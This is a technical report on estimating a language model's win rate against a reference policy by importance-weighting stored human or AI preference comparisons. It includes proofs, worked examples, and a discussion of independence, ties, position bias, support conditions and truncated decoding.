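# Estimating preference win rates by importance sampling from a reference policy's comparisons

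## Win rates, policies and comparison data

A language model's win rate is the probability that a judge, usually a person, prefers its response to an opponent model's response. Developers use it to decide whether a new version of a model improves on an old one. The simplest way to measure it is to run the model and its opponent on the same prompts and ask people which responses they prefer, but this requires new judgments for every new version. Importance sampling, a statistical technique from the 1940s, avoids this by estimating the new model's win rate from existing judgments of the old model's responses, giving some judgments more weight than others.

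Suppose someone asks a language model, "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" This question is the *prompt*, x. One possible *response*, y, recommends cold water and salt, and another, y', recommends a hot wash. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may give y today and y' tomorrow, and we can characterise it by how often it gives each. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model together with its decoding settings (such as the temperature, which controls how often it departs from the most likely wording) is a policy. The *target policy*, π, is the one whose win rate we want. The *reference policy*, π_ref, generated the responses people have already judged, and it also serves as the opponent.

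A rater sees both answers and picks the cold water. A *comparison* consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label recording the rater's choice. Another rater might have picked the hot wash, so the *preference function* g(x, y, y') gives the probability that a rater prefers y to y' for the prompt x. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute the randomness to which rater is asked. If 80 out of 100 raters would choose cold water, g is 0.8, and swapping the two answers makes it 0.2. We don't observe g directly, only labels, each of which is a random draw that favors y with probability g.

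### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and then draws one. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁, …, y_T is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

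Suppose the response "Cold water" consists of two word tokens and an end-of-response marker. If a model gives these probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, the response has probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

The same calculation works for a response that the model did not write. We feed the model the prompt and the finished text, and at each position read off the probability it gives to the next token in the text. This is *teacher forcing*, in which the context for each step comes from the existing text rather than from tokens the model samples. It takes one pass through the model and generates nothing. A second model might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, and so assign "Cold water" a probability of 0.054. In practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the products get very small. For two hundred tokens with a geometric mean probability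 of one half, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) applied this kind of scoring to 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, it compared the probabilities that the model under study assigned to two of its own responses and two from elsewhere. As one would expect, the model's own response was usually more probable, in 84.3% to 96.5% of the pairings depending on the model. A model can score other models' text, but it typically assigns that text a lower probability than its own.

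### The win rate

The win rate averages the preference function over everything that varies:

W(π) = E[ g(x, y, y') ], with x from the prompt distribution, y from π(·|x) and y' from π_ref(·|x)

In a simplified version of the shirt example, the only possible answers are cold water and a hot wash. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the target policy recommends cold water 90% of the time. Raters choose cold water over a hot wash with probability 0.8, and in effect choose at random when both policies give the same answer. Against the reference policy, a cold-water answer then wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 and a hot-wash answer with probability 0.35, so the target policy's win rate is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62. The reference policy's win rate against itself is 0.5. Even a policy that always recommends cold water gets only 0.65, because the reference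 policy recommends the same thing half the time. Win rates depend on the opponent, so 0.65 against one policy may be a better result than 0.8 against another.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this quantity the *total preference* for one policy over another. They proposed training a policy to maximise total preference minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the trained policy and a fixed starting policy. They write μ for the policy that generated the data and serves as the opponent, and π_ref for the policy in the penalty. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one policy, π_ref, for both roles, and this report does the same.

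Much of the literature adds an assumption about g that the win rate can do without. The *Bradley–Terry model* supposes that each response has a numerical reward r, and that the preference probability depends only on the difference:

g(x, y, y') = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. The model can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu and colleagues think that human preferences probably violate the assumption, and cite evidence against transitivity among other things. If everyone prefers y to y', the model also requires an infinite difference in rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a policy trained on such rewards will never produce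 y', however heavy the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With only a few labels this can happen by chance, since a response preferred with probability 0.8 can easily win every comparison. The win rate is an average of g, whatever form g takes, so its definition doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry. The model is involved only if someone uses it to estimate g.

### Why this number and not another

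One could also grade a model by its average reward, for example, or by how often it ranks stored pairs of responses in the same order as raters did. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue from two premises that a form of win rate is the only adequate measure when preference data are all we have.

- *Preference-consistency.* Where there is one prompt, one possible response and one possible opposing response, the score must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer the response.
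- *Prevalence-consistency.* The score of a mixture must be the mixture of the scores. A model that acts like model 1 on 70% of draws and like model 2 on the rest must get 0.7 of the first score plus 0.3 of the second, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

In the proof, the first premise determines the score for single points. Any discrete distribution over prompts, responses or opposing responses is a mixture of single points, so applying the second premise three times determines the score for all discrete distributions. That score is the average of h(g), which Zhang and Ranganath call the h-win rate. When h leaves its input unchanged, the h-win rate is the ordinary win rate.

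Ranking accuracy on stored pairs violates the second premise because it weights responses by how often they occur in the dataset, not by how often the model produces them. Average reward satisfies the premises only under the Bradley–Terry model, where it equals the h-win rate up to a constant when h is the log-odds function.

The result depends mostly on the second premise, which one can reasonably reject. A developer may sensibly care about performance on the worst tenth of prompts, but the premise excludes this measure because it is not linear in the prompt distribution. The theorem also leaves h open, and the choice of h can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P wins with probability 0.6 on each of two prompts, while model Q wins with probability 0.99 on one and 0.2 on the other. P has the higher ordinary win rate, 0.6 to 0.595, but Q has the higher average log-odds, 1.60 to 0.41. The theorem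 therefore narrows the choice to a family of measures, and choosing the ordinary win rate from that family requires a further reason.

There is a good reason to use the ordinary win rate for estimation. Each label is a 0 or a 1 with mean g, so averaging labels estimates the average of g without further modelling. A single label gives no such unbiased estimate of the log-odds of g, which is why methods that work directly on stored labels estimate the ordinary win rate.

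### Old labels and a new policy

In the comparison data, the reference policy produced two independent responses, Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽²⁾, to each of n prompts X, and a rater gave each pair a label Z, equal to 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. The new policy π that we want to evaluate has no labeled responses of its own. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) observe in *OTROPE* that human labels are expensive and slow to collect, while models change quickly, so the available labels typically describe earlier models than the one under evaluation.

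One can estimate a win rate by generating responses from both policies, paying raters for **fresh labels**, and averaging the labels. The estimate is unbiased, and with n independent labels its standard error is at most 0.5/√n. Reducing that to 0.01, roughly what it takes to tell a win rate of 0.52 from 0.50, requires some 2,500 labels, and the next policy needs 2,500 more. Choosing the prompts well helps a little. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested methods that pick the most informative prompts to label, and counted how often each needed fewer samples than uniform random sampling. The best method, which uses a language model's estimate of the preference probability for each prompt, beat uniform sampling by up to about 9% on that count. Two others did worse than uniform sampling.

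The second route uses a **preference model**, a fitted estimate of g. This *direct method* generates responses from π, has the preference model compare each with the stored reference responses to the same prompt, and averages the results. It needs no new human labels, and the preference model may be another language model acting as judge. Its weakness is bias, which generating more responses will not remove. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model is usually fitted without knowing which policy it will evaluate, so it may be accurate for the old policy's responses but poor for the new policy's.

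The third route is **reweighting the old labels**. The stored comparisons stay unchanged, but each response is weighted in proportion to the likelihood ratio w = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), so responses that are more likely under the new policy than under the reference policy count for more. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same method to retrain a reward model on old comparisons as the policy drifts away from the one that produced them, and cites the cost and delay of new human comparisons as the reason.

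The direct method needs new responses from π but not their probabilities. Reweighting uses only the stored responses, but it needs their teacher-forced probabilities under both policies, which are not always available. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, note that models behind a commercial interface typically return text without token probabilities. Sometimes the reference policy is unknown because several models wrote the responses in the dataset. In that case, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it by fine-tuning a model on the stored responses. They also combine reweighting and the direct method in a doubly robust estimator.

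### Where the method came from

Importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to learn about another, developed in nuclear physics. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the classical formula in a paper that Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation dated 14 June 1949. A paper by Gerald Goertzel followed a week later. Both men belonged to a group that studied how neutrons and gamma rays lose strength in thick shields, and the technique was meant to steer simulated particles into the regions that mattered most for the answer. They first called it "quota sampling", but dropped the name by 1950, partly because statisticians already used it for something else. The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked at the time that survey samplers had known the method for years.

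In this early work, the analyst chose the sampling distribution to make the estimate more precise. *Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation, reports that Hammersley and Handscomb still presented importance sampling in 1964 chiefly as a way to reduce variance. But stored comparisons come from a reference policy that nobody chose with the new policy in mind, so reweighting them can increase variance enormously.

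Statisticians encountered this second situation in surveys, and Dudík and colleagues trace the weighting they use to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work. In reinforcement learning, the problem is called *off-policy evaluation*, which means using data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, credits Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, with bringing importance sampling to the problem. He also shows that the ratio for a sequence of actions reduces to a product of one ratio per step, or per token for a language model, because the probabilities of everything the policy does not control cancel.

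The subject became popular through simpler applications. A website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. A doctor sees how a patient fared on only one treatment. Dudík and colleagues treat both as the same problem, and note that a website can use its logs to estimate what a new rule for choosing advertisements would earn, without trying the rule on real visitors. Work on language models came later. Xiang and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Bhargava and others as formulating off-policy evaluation from logged human feedback, with a focus on ranking models. In all the older work, though, each record holds one action and one reward, whereas a comparison holds two responses and one label for the pair. Xu and colleagues worked out how to apply the weights to comparisons.

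## The reweighting identity and its proof

Both responses in a stored comparison came from the reference policy, but the new policy could have written either of them. Xu and colleagues therefore give each response its own weight, and count that weight only if the response won:

W(π) = ½ E[ w(Y⁽¹⁾) Z + w(Y⁽²⁾) (1 − Z) ]

The expectation is over the stored comparisons. Z is 1 if Y⁽¹⁾ won and 0 if Y⁽²⁾ won, and w is the likelihood ratio, which must be finite. We can estimate the win rate without sampling responses from π by averaging the bracketed expression over the stored comparisons and halving the result.

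### The proof

Take the term with Y⁽¹⁾ by itself. If we hold the prompt and both responses fixed, the weight is a constant and only the label is still random. The mean of the label is the preference function, so

E[ w(Y⁽¹⁾) Z ] = E[ w(Y⁽¹⁾) g(X, Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽²⁾) ]

Now hold only the prompt x and the opposing response y' fixed, and average over every response y that π_ref might have given as Y⁽¹⁾:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] × g(x, y, y') = Σ_y π(y|x) × g(x, y, y')

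The reference probabilities cancel. This step is a *change of measure*: a weighted average over responses from π_ref has become an unweighted average over responses from π. The opposing response still comes from π_ref, so averaging over it and over the prompts gives the win rate:

E[ w(Y⁽¹⁾) Z ] = W(π)

In the term with Y⁽²⁾, 1 − Z equals 1 when Y⁽²⁾ wins. Its mean given X, Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽²⁾ is 1 − g(X, Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽²⁾), which equals g(X, Y⁽²⁾, Y⁽¹⁾) because one of the two responses must win. Repeating the steps above with the responses exchanged gives E[ w(Y⁽²⁾)(1 − Z) ] = W(π). Half the sum of the two terms is therefore W(π), which proves the identity.

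Each term is an unbiased estimator on its own, which we can call the *one-sided form*. It equals zero whenever the other response wins, so it discards the information from that comparison. The *two-sided form* uses every comparison twice, once for each response, and Xu and colleagues attribute the lower variance of their doubly robust estimator to this double use.

The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so the identity holds even when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The only property of g that the proof needs is that g(x, y, y') and g(x, y', y) add up to one.

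### Half the average weight of the winners

Exactly one of Z and 1 − Z equals 1, so the bracket always reduces to a single number, the likelihood ratio of the response that won:

W(π) = ½ E[ w(winner) ]

The estimator is half the average likelihood ratio of the winning responses. The losing responses drop out, so we only need to compute the winners' probabilities under the two models.

It may seem odd that the losers don't matter, but their weights carry no extra information about the expected value. Over all reference responses the average weight is 1, so the average for winners and the average for losers must sum to 2. This gives another way to write the identity:

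W(π) = ½ + ¼ E[ w(winner) − w(loser) ]

A policy beats the reference policy, then, exactly when winning responses have a higher average likelihood ratio than losing ones.

We can also derive the identity from the distribution of the winning response. Let G(x, y) be the probability that y beats a random response from π_ref. A response y is the winner of a comparison with probability 2 π_ref(y|x) G(x, y), with the factor of 2 because y could be either Y⁽¹⁾ or Y⁽²⁾. Multiplying by w(y) replaces π_ref with π, and summing over y gives twice the win rate.

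Zhang and Ranganath study this distribution of winners because a model learns it when developers fine-tune it only on preferred responses. They prove that such a model has a win rate of 0.5 plus twice the variance of G under the reference policy, averaged over prompts. Their theorem follows almost immediately from the identity. A policy that copies the winners has w = 2G, so its win rate is the average of 2G² under the reference policy, which equals 0.5 plus twice the variance because G averages one half for every prompt. If raters rank a very large number of equally likely responses without ever disagreeing, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and copying the winners gives a win rate of 2/3.

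### An example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Raters prefer A to B with probability 0.4, A to C with probability 0.2, and B to C with probability 0.3. When the two responses in a comparison are identical, each wins with probability 0.5.

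Against a random reference response, A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.51 for B and 0.71 for C.

| Response | π_ref | π | Likelihood ratio w | Probability of beating a reference response | Share of all winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.410 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.284 |

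The target policy's win rate, computed by direct summation, is 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.59. Reweighting gives the same value. The average likelihood ratio over the winners is 0.410 × 0.4 + 0.306 × 1 + 0.284 × 2.5 = 1.18, and half of this is 0.59.

With real data we would have a list of winners instead of their exact shares. If A won four of ten comparisons, B three and C three, the average ratio would be (4 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2.5) / 10 = 1.21 and the estimate would be 0.605. If C won all ten, the estimate would be 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. The identity guarantees only that the estimates are right on average over repeated datasets, not that each one lies between 0 and 1.

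When the target policy is the reference policy, every ratio is 1 and the two-sided estimate is exactly one half, regardless of the labels. The one-sided estimate is then the fraction of comparisons that Y⁽¹⁾ won, which is one half only on average. Checking that the two-sided estimate equals one half is a good test of the code that computes the probabilities, but it can't detect errors in the labels.

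An earlier paper, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024), also applies importance sampling to preference data, but it measures how often a policy would choose the winner of each stored pair if it picked between the two responses in proportion to their probabilities. Its objective is the average of π(winner) / (π(winner) + π(loser)). In the example, this is 0.538 for the target policy and 0.462 for the reference policy, while their win rates are 0.59 and 0.5. The objective can be sensible to maximise in training, but it describes a policy that chooses between two finished responses, whereas a language model has to write its own.

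### Why the two draws must be independent

Zhang and Ranganath divide comparison data into four components: a distribution of prompts, a source for each of the two responses, and the preference function. Reweighting replaces one response source and leaves the other three components unchanged. Each assumption behind the identity concerns one of these components.

The change of measure holds y' fixed and treats the other response as a draw from π_ref. This is correct only if the two responses are independent given the prompt. A data collector can easily break this condition, for example by discarding pairs of identical responses because they seem pointless to judge.

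In the three-response example, 38% of pairs are identical. If we discard them and apply the formula to the rest, the estimate is 0.718 instead of 0.59. Discarding these pairs changes the distribution of responses in the data, because A is the most common response and so is removed most often. The test with π = π_ref would not catch the mistake, since every ratio is still 1. We can instead keep identical pairs in the average without paying a rater to compare them, because the winner has the same likelihood ratio whichever copy wins.

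Other ways of choosing pairs are harder to correct for. A collector might select two responses because they differ a lot, or ask the model for a second answer while showing it the first. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the correct weight then depends on the joint distribution of the pair, which we can't compute from the probabilities of the individual responses.

Sometimes the joint distribution is known, as in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), where policies produce a ranked list without repeats. The paper weights each list by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Where raters' preferences don't depend on the order of the list, it uses the probabilities of the unordered set instead, which gives less extreme ratios. It estimates the probability that raters most prefer the response the policy put first. This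 differs from the win rate because both responses in a two-item list come from the new policy, with no outside opponent.

### The same prompts and the same judges

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the weight for a comparison as the probability of the whole record under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The probabilities of the prompt and the label appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and they cancel because we have assumed that they are the same under both policies.

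If the prompts change, the identity still gives the correct win rate for the old prompts, but not for the new ones. Suppose a new model wins 70% of the time on programming questions and 50% on everything else. If programming makes up a fifth of the stored prompts but four fifths of what users ask now, the reweighted estimate will be close to 0.54, while the current win rate is 0.66. We could correct for this by multiplying each weight by a second ratio, the prompt's current probability divided by its old probability, but nobody has a source for these probabilities as good as the one language models provide for responses.

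Labels must depend only on the prompt, the two responses and chance. Causal inference calls this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of it failing. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like such answers more than other people do. The people who judge technical answers therefore differ from the people who judge plain ones.

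How much this matters for the win rate depends on how raters are matched with responses. If experts ask different questions from everyone else, but the model responds to the question alone, then for each prompt the responses are still independent of the rater, and the preference function is an average over the kind of people who ask that question. This independence can fail when the response influences who judges it. If a company sends jargon-heavy answers to doctors and the rest to a general panel, the old labels reflect that assignment, and reweighting estimates the new policy's win rate under the same assignment, not what the general panel would think of all its answers.

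The same reasoning applies to AI judges. If a language model supplied the labels, g is that model's preference function, and the reweighted estimate is a win rate as judged by that model.

### Ties and position bias

Many labelling schemes let raters declare a tie. The simplest treatment is to set Z to one half, so that a tie counts as half a win for each response. The two values of g still sum to one, so the proof doesn't change. A tied comparison then contributes the average of the two likelihood ratios, so we need the probabilities of both responses. Dropping ties, like dropping identical pairs, is a mistake because the responses in the remaining comparisons are no longer independent draws from π_ref.

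Some datasets record only whether Y⁽¹⁾ won outright, so ties are coded as Z = 0. The term with Y⁽¹⁾ then counts ties as losses, and the term with Y⁽²⁾ counts them as wins. Their average counts each tie as half a win, so the two-sided form remains unbiased, while either one-sided form is biased by half the tie rate.

Position bias cancels in a similar way. Judges often favour a response because of where it appears. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, and showed them every pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. Letting the judges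 declare a tie and adding a reflection step together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

With position bias, the probability that y beats y' depends on which is shown first, so g(x, y, y') and g(x, y', y) no longer sum to one. If Y⁽¹⁾ is always the response shown first, the term with Y⁽¹⁾ estimates the target policy's win rate when its response is shown first, and the term with Y⁽²⁾ estimates it when its response is shown second. The two-sided form averages the two.

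This order-averaged win rate is what we would get from new labels under *balanced presentation*, which *OSCAR* (2026) defines as showing each pair in either order with equal probability. Someone collecting new labels has to arrange this, but the stored comparisons are already balanced because both responses come from the same policy and either was equally likely to come first.

Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of a position, but it can't recover the judgments the judge would have made on content where position decided instead. *OSCAR* also describes a judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders. With such a judge, every policy would have an order-averaged win rate of almost exactly one half. Milder bias also moves win rates toward one half, but by less. If position alone decided 53% of comparisons, a policy with a true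 win rate of 0.59 would appear to have one of about 0.54. Differences between policies shrink accordingly, so detecting them takes more data.

The order in which a dataset stores its responses can also cause errors. Preference datasets often list the winner first and the loser second. If we mistake these columns for Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽²⁾, Z is always 1, and the one-sided form gives the full average ratio of the winners, 1.18 in the example. The two-sided form still gives 0.59, because it depends on which response won, not on the column order.

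### Other opponents

So far one policy has produced both responses. Suppose instead that Y⁽¹⁾ comes from model P and Y⁽²⁾ from model Q, and we want to evaluate π. Schweisthal and colleagues treat this case for Best-of-N policies, and the algebra is the same for any target. If we reweight only Y⁽¹⁾, with the ratio π/P, the opposing response is still an ordinary draw from Q. The average of the ratio times Z is then the win rate of π against Q, and we don't need Q's probabilities to compute it. If we reweight only Y⁽²⁾, with the ratio π/Q, we get the win rate of π against P. The average of the two is the win rate against an opponent that acts like P half the time and like Q the other half, which may not be a useful comparison.

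The opponent may also be a group of models. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, Xiang and colleagues define a policy's value as its win rate against a pool of opponents. Each comparison pairs a candidate response with one from the pool, so only the candidate response needs a weight.

If models from the pool wrote both responses, we can treat the pool as a single reference policy whose probabilities are the average of its members' probabilities. For the two-sided form, this works only if the dataset's creators chose the model for each response separately. If they always paired two different models, one response carries information about which model wrote the other, so the two responses are not independent.

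Finally, we may want to know how π does against a policy ρ that wrote none of the stored responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper on training models through such contests, takes the direct route. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) estimates the preference for one policy over another by drawing 2,000 samples, each with a prompt and a fresh response from both policies, and asking a large language model to pick the better one. To use old comparisons instead, we have to reweight both responses. With v(y) = ρ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the same proof gives

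win rate of π against ρ = ½ E[ w(winner) × v(loser) ]

The winner represents a response from π, and the loser represents a response from ρ. If ρ is the reference policy, v is always 1 and the identity reduces to the original one.

Suppose that in the three-response example ρ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Then v is 0.2, 1 and 3 for these responses, and the formula gives a win rate of 0.47. The policy therefore loses narrowly to ρ, although it beats the reference policy. The largest weight rises from 2.5, when the reference policy was the opponent, to 7.5, for a comparison in which both responses are C.

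*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also multiplies two ratios, but uses the new policy π for both, because it aims to train a reward model on the kind of pairs that π would produce. This weighting would be useless for estimating a win rate, because it compares π with itself and so gives one half for every policy.

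## When the likelihood ratio is finite

The proof of the identity divides by π_ref(y|x), which requires that probability to be positive. If the target policy can produce a response that the reference policy never would, no stored comparison contains that response, and no reweighting can supply it. The *support condition* excludes this case by requiring π_ref(y|x) to be positive wherever π(y|x) is. Mathematicians call this *absolute continuity* of π with respect to π_ref. The condition still allows the reference policy to produce responses that the target policy never does, and those responses get a weight of zero.

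### From a finite ratio to a bounded one

The support condition makes every ratio finite and is sufficient for the identity to hold. It is also sufficient for the estimate to converge to the win rate as comparisons accumulate, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. The mean weight of the winners is twice the win rate, so it is at most 2.

However, the estimate can converge very slowly. A standard error also requires the estimate's variance to be finite. The variance is finite if the ratio w has a finite *second moment*, the average of w² under π_ref, because a response is at most twice as common among winners as among all reference responses.

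A *uniform bound* is stronger still. It requires that w never exceed a single number B for any prompt or response, which implies a second moment of at most B. Xu and colleagues call this assumption *coverage* and impose it on both the true ratio and the ratio computed with an estimated reference policy. They need it for their formula for the doubly robust estimator's error, for the estimator's double robustness and efficiency, and for their guarantee about policies trained with that estimator, but not for the identity. When they train models, they clip the ratio, which bounds the weights they use but not the true ratios.

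The bound on the likelihood ratio is partly a convenience. If the reference policy is known, a finite second moment of the ratio is enough to give the doubly robust estimator finite variance, because the labels and the preference model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. *Exogenous Matching* (2024), a paper on estimating counterfactuals, similarly assumes a finite second moment instead of bounded weights, but its guarantee then holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

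When response length is bounded, the support condition implies the uniform bound for language models. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many responses, and only finitely many prompts fit in its context window. There are therefore only finitely many ratios, and if each is finite, so is the largest.

But B, the bound on the likelihood ratio, can be extremely large. If the target policy gives each token just 1.1 times the reference policy's probability, the ratio for a 500-token response is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence once there are about 4,600 × B² comparisons. That is 115,000 comparisons when B = 5, and about 10⁴⁵ when B = 5 × 10²⁰. A theorem that assumes only that some bound exists applies in both cases but is useful only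 in the first. Best-of-N policies are an exception because their ratio cannot exceed N.

### A finite ratio with infinite variance

Without a length limit, the ratio can be finite for every response while its second moment is infinite. Suppose two policies differ only in when they stop. After each token, the reference policy stops with probability a and the target policy with probability b, so a response of k tokens has probability a(1−a)^(k−1) under one and b(1−b)^(k−1) under the other. The ratio is

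w(k) = (b/a) × [ (1−b) / (1−a) ]^(k−1)

This is finite for every k. To get the second moment, we square it, multiply by the reference probability and sum over all lengths:

E[w²] = (b²/a) × Σ_k [ (1−b)² / (1−a) ]^(k−1)

The sum is a geometric series, which converges only if (1−b)² is less than 1−a. When a = 0.5, reference responses average two tokens, and the series converges only if b is above 0.293. At b = 0.3, the target's responses average 3.3 tokens, the common ratio is 0.98, and the second moment is 0.18 / 0.02 = 9. At b = 0.2, the target's responses average five tokens, the common ratio is 1.28, and the second moment is infinite.

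Each extra token halves the probability that the reference policy gets that far. With b = 0.2 it also multiplies the weight by 1.6, and so the squared weight by 2.56. The squared weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and very long, very rare responses dominate the sum. The estimate still converges to the win rate, but cutting its typical error by a factor of ten takes roughly 1,300 times as many comparisons, where a finite variance would require 100 times as many. (This supposes that long responses win a reasonable share of their comparisons.)

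A cap of 100 tokens makes the second moment finite again, at about 5 × 10¹⁰. In practice this is hardly an improvement, because whether the second moment is finite matters less than whether it is small compared with the number of comparisons.

### How decoding breaks support

A language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step, which gives every response a nonzero probability too. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable* that sampling from the full vocabulary therefore satisfies the support condition, at least in exact arithmetic. This holds at any temperature above zero.

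The trouble is that people rarely want text sampled this way. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that the training loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so trained models keep a little probability on every word, including nonsensical ones. *Truncation* sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest to add up to one. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define the common rules by the tokens they keep:

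- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- *Min-p* keeps tokens at least some fraction as probable as the most probable one.
- *ε-sampling* keeps tokens with a probability above a fixed threshold ε.

Truncation is routine. For example, NVIDIA lists temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 as the recommended settings for the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. Truncation can also remove reasonable continuations. Hewitt and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document that starts with "Donald", so top-p 0.95 removes every other continuation. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model sampled with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. They found that the most probable token alone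 passed the top-p threshold at 60% of positions, so it was the only token that could be sampled there.

Truncating the reference policy can make the likelihood ratio infinite, whereas truncating only the target policy just sets some ratios to zero. Truncating both policies with the same settings doesn't restore support, because the tokens removed depend on each model's own probabilities, and the target policy may keep a token that the reference policy has dropped.

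Small losses of probability at each token compound over a response. Wang and colleagues report that, on a 2-billion-parameter model with the same sampler, the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average. Suppose the figure were exactly 99% at every step, and we wanted to evaluate the untruncated model using comparisons from a truncated version with the same weights. The chance that a 200-token response from the untruncated model contains only kept tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% of its 200-token responses could never appear in the data.

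*Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, is the extreme case. A greedy reference policy has one possible response to each prompt, so its comparisons pair that response with itself. A greedy target policy satisfies the support condition if the reference policy samples from the full vocabulary, but its one response will probably not be in the data. If it were, its weight would be 1/π_ref(y|x), which is about 10⁶⁰ for the 200-token response in the first section, with a typical token probability of one half.

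Other restrictions have the same effect as truncation. If the reference system banned certain tokens, forced its output into a fixed format or stopped after 500 tokens, any response that breaks the restriction is outside its support.

A subtler problem arises when the two models use different tokenizers, because the ratio must then use the probabilities of texts instead of token sequences. If both tokenizers can fall back on single bytes, as many can, either model can in principle write any text, and the support condition holds. But a text's probability is the sum over all the token sequences that produce it, of which there are usually many. Teacher forcing on the standard split gives only one term of that sum, so the computed ratio is an approximation even where the true one is finite.

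### Replaying the mask

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning systems, because they train a model on responses sampled from a slightly older version of it. One remedy is to turn truncation off. Yang and colleagues set top-p to 1.0 and used no top-k limit in their experiments to keep full support.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) kept truncation because it stops the model from training on extremely improbable tokens. The system saves a *mask* recording which tokens the sampler kept at each step and applies it to the newer policy during training, so both policies choose from the same tokens. Wang and colleagues examined 19 training programs. Four can replay a saved mask, two recompute the kept set, one offers an equivalent correction and one does not allow truncation. The other eleven have no correction, although about half of them leave truncation off by default.

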